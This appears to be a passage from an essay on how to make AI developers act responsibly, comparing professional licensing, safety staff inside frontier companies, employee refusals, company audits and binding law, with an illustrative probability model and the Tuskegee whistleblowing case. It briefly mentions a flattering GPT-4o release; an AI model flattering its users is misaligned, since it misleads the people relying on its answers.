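- Medicine has ethics committees and other tested ways to turn principles into decisions about particular cases.
- A doctor who breaks the rules can lose her licence. A programmer whom the ACM expels can go back to work the next morning.

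Mittelstadt therefore suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police. He found it odd that we license professions that serve the public but not the people who build systems to replace those professionals' judgement.

The investment advisers' exam is encouraging for licensing, since it was a condition of a licence and seems to have reduced misconduct. But Mittelstadt himself thought that licensing was unlikely to come soon. Earlier proposals to license computing professionals had little success. So many people work on a large AI system that a fault can rarely be traced to one of them. A disciplinary board also needs a standard to judge people by, and the profession had no agreed limit on sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o.

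A narrower scheme might avoid some of these problems. In the United States, a licensed engineer generally has to approve the plans for a public bridge. Governments could likewise require a licensed evaluator to approve the safety tests of each frontier model. If she refused, her employer couldn't have an unlicensed colleague approve them instead, and any licensed colleague who approved them would risk his own livelihood.

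Courts could also create professional duties without waiting for licences. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes judging an AI developer by what a prudent expert would have done. Much would then depend on how courts treated common practice in the industry. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) cites *Bolam*, an English case under which professionals are not negligent if a responsible body of their peers accepts what they did, provided the practice stands up to logical scrutiny. That rule would encourage developers to agree on standards, but it could also protect those who met a lax one. An American court was stricter in 1932, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), when it found that operating a tugboat without a working radio receiver breached the duty of care, even though tugs commonly sailed without one.

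### Placing careful people inside frontier companies

*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, updated 2024), by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, makes a cautious case for joining one. Safety staff at the few companies that build the most powerful models have better models to study and more computing power than outsiders, and some of their jobs are very hard to fill. A skilled and careful person can therefore reduce the risk from inside, even if the company as a whole increases it.

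The advice covers fewer jobs than the title may suggest. It recommends work on safety research, security and policy, but warns readers off most other jobs unless they trust the company's leaders, because those jobs mainly help the company build powerful AI sooner. It also says that a wish to influence the company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join. So even this argument for joining relies mainly on the work that safety staff do, and only a little on their role as the company's conscience. (80,000 Hours discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president.)

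The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model Claude, although he shares many of the critics' fears. He thinks that AI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, that Anthropic itself could cause the disaster, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. But he also thinks that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, and that his own work there could be worthwhile even if he is wrong about that.

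Some people want safety effort to go only into slowing AI down. Carlsmith replies that one purpose of buying time is to learn how to make AI safe, so somebody has to do that work. Companies can also support restraint, for instance by sharing evidence of danger. Carlsmith concedes that his pay and colleagues may distort his judgement, and that Anthropic may already employ too much of the field's talent.

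Critics of doing safety work at a frontier company argue that it mostly helps the company build and sell stronger models. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. 80,000 Hours accepts that this technique helped people control models but also arguably sped up the whole field. Critics add that respected safety staff reassure policymakers who ought to be alarmed, and that a company racing its competitors will not stop on its safety staff's advice.

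Much of the disagreement stems from different views on whether the kind of research that companies do can make superintelligent AI safe. People who think it can may consider even a tiny improvement in the odds worth a career, while those who think it can't will see working at an AI company as doing little except speeding up AI development.

*Ten people on the inside* considers a less hopeful case, in which a company says it takes the risks seriously but only ten of its staff do. They could introduce only measures that cause the company less trouble than firing them would. Safety researchers who discussed the idea guessed that the ten might get between 0.3 and 3 percent of the company's computing power. The researchers disagreed about whether any measure could be useful without getting in anyone's way.

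### When does a refusal matter?

People who take harmful jobs sometimes argue that someone else would do the work anyway. 80,000 Hours replies that a job offer is evidence that you would do the work better than the next candidate, so you would do more harm in a harmful job than they would. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that AI companies can't find enough good people. Common-sense morality gives you a reason not to do harmful work yourself, even if someone else will do it.

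Suppose an engineer turns down a job building more powerful models. The company has a 70 percent chance of hiring someone 90 percent as productive, and a 30 percent chance of leaving the post empty for a year. On average it loses 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1, or 37 percent of a year of her work. These numbers are invented. If the company could always find an equally good replacement, it would lose nothing.

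The same reasoning applies to good work. If Anthropic has many qualified applicants for a safety job, the person it hires adds only the difference between her work and what the runner-up would have done. Someone who says her refusal to join would change nothing, because she is replaceable, can't also take full credit for the safety work she would do there. She might add more at a company with hardly any safety staff, if she were willing to work there.

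Refusing to do a task is least likely to make a difference when the task is routine, the person acts alone and a rival sells the same product. When Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI supplied its models instead. Refusal is more likely to work when the people refusing have rare skills, as did the nine Google engineers who would not build the air gap security feature. It is also more likely to work when many people act together. OpenAI could not have replaced the 700 employees who threatened to quit in a week.

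The effect of a refusal also depends on when it happens. A company that loses a specialist a year before a launch can train another, but if she leaves the week before, it may have to delay. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells staff at frontier companies that their "rare expertise and influence" may disappear soon, presumably because AI will take over more of their work. If so, a refusal that would make a difference this year may make little in a few years.

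Developers sometimes refuse work without anyone outside the company noticing. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed an engineer whose team had received a request to track garment workers' movements. She watched videos of people working from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m. and worried that the software would report anyone who took a break. Her team kept putting other projects first until the client went away. The client may have found another supplier, in which case the refusal kept the engineers out of the project but did not protect the garment workers.

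### Changing how companies decide

That engineer could see whom the project would affect because she had watched the videos. Many of the 27 AI engineers in the study were further from the consequences because they built components for other people to use. They tended to think somebody earlier or later in the chain should deal with any harm. One had made a translation demo and expected the next engineer to handle its biases. Another compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses the pipes as gun barrels.

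The sample was small and included only one woman, so it can't show how common this attitude is. But it suggests that ethics training has a limit, because engineers can each be honest and careful about their own components while nobody checks the whole system. Something similar happened with the teams of AI agents in the sepsis experiment.

Later work has mostly extended this argument. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) repeats that people may ignore harms outside the part they control, and *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which each company can plausibly blame another. *No One to Blame* (2026) finds the same problem inside single companies, when several teams or levels of management share responsibility. Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* lists the division of work as one of four barriers, along with the belief that technology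 is neutral, a lack of power to act, and organisational culture.

Some companies respond by making one person responsible for ethics. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people, most of them with some such responsibility, at technology companies with more than 1,000 employees. They found that these "ethics owners" tended to work within the industry's assumptions, such as the belief that talented engineers are the best judges of what their products might do. Ethics codes and training fit this assumption well. When something goes wrong, the company can then blame an engineer's bad decision instead of the way it organises the work.

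Mittelstadt thinks that professional codes conveniently direct attention to unethical individuals and away from unethical business models. He therefore wants an ethics for companies as well as licences for developers.

Company procedures can also fail when everyone follows them. Metcalf and colleagues cite Diane Vaughan's research on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. NASA's engineers and managers had followed sensible-looking procedures for judging risk, and these gradually led them to accept signs of danger as normal. An AI company could come to accept failed safety tests in the same way, tolerating a slightly worse result at each launch because the previous launch caused no disaster.

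*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes that internal auditors check each product against the company's declared principles before release, which would give vague principles a practical use. Managers who can ignore the auditors will probably do so when a launch is at stake, so the auditors would need authority like that of the safety lead in the sepsis experiment.

### Binding every company

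One executive told Metcalf and colleagues that a company that follows rules its rivals don't have is "at a disadvantage". The main argument for law starts from this complaint:

1. Restraint costs a company time, money or customers.
2. Less careful rivals gain what it loses.
3. A careful company that holds back alone therefore loses influence, and may not make the world safer.
4. A rule that binds all the rivals removes the penalty for being careful.

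The signers of *Pacing the Frontier*, who asked for tools to slow AI research, reasoned in much the same way. Mowshowitz collected some of their explanations in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that competition "rewards whichever company or country is willing to move fastest". Carlsmith agrees that the best solution in principle is to stop everyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely.

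The first premise is not always true. Mowshowitz thinks that AI companies spend so little on safety that spending more would serve their own interests, even if it slowed them slightly. A company persuaded of this would spend more without a law requiring it. The argument for law is strongest for expensive measures, such as cancelling a model that customers want.

The fourth premise depends on whom the rule covers. An American law can't bind a Chinese developer, and Wolfe doubts that greater openness within one country could solve an international race. Before the Hugging Face break-in, Mowshowitz thought it was too early to force a slowdown, partly because the available tools were poor. But he wanted governments to start building better ones immediately, because they wouldn't have time to do so in an emergency.

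A law must also specify who has to obey it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. This would make it harder for suppliers to shift responsibility for every problem down the supply chain. However, some dangers appear only when several companies' components work together, and each supplier may truthfully say it didn't know about them.

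### A model of the steps

These positions partly reflect different views of which step in fixing a hazard fails most often. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that someone at a company notices a serious hazard and a 40% chance that they then report it. If they do, there is a 30% chance that the company heeds the report, and then a 50% chance that it sticks to its decision to fix the hazard. It might reverse that decision after a rival's launch, for instance.

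| Change | Calculation | Hazards stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 | 3% |
| Reporting doubles | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 | 6% |
| Reporting and heeding double | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 12% |
| Staff notice every hazard | 1 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 | 6% |
| The company heeds every report | 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 × 0.5 | 10% |

The effects of improvements at different steps multiply, so a programme that encourages reports prevents twice as many additional hazards in a company that is twice as likely to heed them. The weakest step has the most room for improvement. The number of hazards stopped would more than triple if managers heeded every report, but only double if engineers noticed every hazard. That favours working on managers only if changing their behaviour isn't much harder than training engineers.

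So far the model has a single potential reporter. If five people each have a 20 percent chance of noticing and reporting a hazard (0.5 × 0.4), and they act independently, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. If the company is no more likely to heed several reports than one, it stops 10 percent of hazards. But people with the same training and assumptions tend to miss the same things. If all five always succeed or fail together, the share of hazards stopped falls back to 3 percent. If they act independently but each is half as likely to report because the others could, the share is 6 percent.

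Rival companies can make a much larger difference. Suppose three companies could each release a model that helps people make a new pathogen, and a single release is enough to cause a disaster. Each company has a 12 percent chance of stopping its own release. If they decide independently, the chance of preventing all three releases is 0.12³, or about 0.2 percent. If a decision to stop at any one company also bound the other two, the chance would be 1 − 0.88³, or about 32 percent.

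The staff are equally ethical in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from whether a warning at one company affects the others. That is a strong argument for shared rules when one careless developer can endanger everyone. But if one company's warning bound the whole industry, false alarms would spread too, so somebody would have to check each warning first. What rivals do also matters less when a product mainly harms its own users. For example, a company that makes its chatbot less flattering protects its users whatever other companies do.

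### Comparing the options

The entries in this table are rough judgements, and a good scheme of any kind could beat a bad scheme of another.

| | Reach | Speed | Durability | Main cost | Ease of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed profession | All licensed developers in a country | Years | High, if the law requires a licence | Exams, disciplinary boards and fewer people able to do the work | Fairly good, using exam changes and disciplinary records |
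| Careful people in frontier companies | Usually one team | Weeks or months | Low, since people leave or lose influence | Talent that other organisations could have used | Poor, because nobody sees what would have happened without them |
| Company structure and incentives | One company, though others may copy it | Weeks or months | Lasts until leaders change their minds | Delayed launches and staff time | Good in principle, but the company holds the data |
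| Binding rules | All companies the law covers | Usually years, but days in an emergency | High on paper, low without enforcement | Inspectors, compliance and political effort | Good for common harms, poor for rare disasters |

A charity that funds AI safety work can show within months that a course raised test scores, but it may never be able to show that a campaign for a law prevented a disaster. If it funds only what it can measure, it will tend to favour courses even where the law would do more good. Some studies did find that random inspections reduced injuries, so the effect of law on AI safety is hard to measure mainly because the worst AI harms are rare.

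The options can also undermine one another. Mittelstadt argues that when companies sign up to ethical principles, they give policymakers a reason not to regulate. Safety staff who make a reckless company look responsible could have the same effect. This is plausible, but it is hard to tell how often it happens, because governments usually have several reasons for not regulating.

A person's position also limits the choice. A computing lecturer can teach ethics next term but can't rewrite a company's launch process, and an official who drafts AI law can't hire a company's safety staff. Each can still help by making their own step support the next one. The lecturer could teach students to write warnings that managers will find hard to dismiss, and the official could require companies to answer such warnings in writing.

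### Why rules need conscientious people

Mittelstadt considers it unacceptable for the public to have to rely on developers' personal convictions. But rules also rely on people's convictions. People have to draft rules that companies can't easily evade, run the tests honestly, and tell the regulator when a company breaks the rules. New York City's hiring law achieved little partly because too few people reported violations to the regulator.

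New hazards also tend to appear before there are rules about them. OpenAI added launch tests for sycophancy only after the GPT-4o episode, and a regulator listing required tests a year earlier might well have left sycophancy out too. Until a rule exists, the public depends on someone who notices something odd and pursues it.

One example comes from medical research. Starting in 1932, the US Public Health Service studied hundreds of black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, and withheld treatment from them even after penicillin became available. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service, objected internally in 1966 and 1968, but his superiors continued the study. In 1972 he gave the story to a journalist, and the public outcry ended the study within months.

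Peter Buxtun recognized that the Tuskegee syphilis study was unethical and objected to it for six years, but his employer, the US Public Health Service, did not end it until the press reported on it. Congress then passed the National Research Act of 1974, which led to a requirement that review boards approve federally funded research on people. The law might have come much later without Buxtun, but it meant that later patients no longer had to depend on an employee like him to object.
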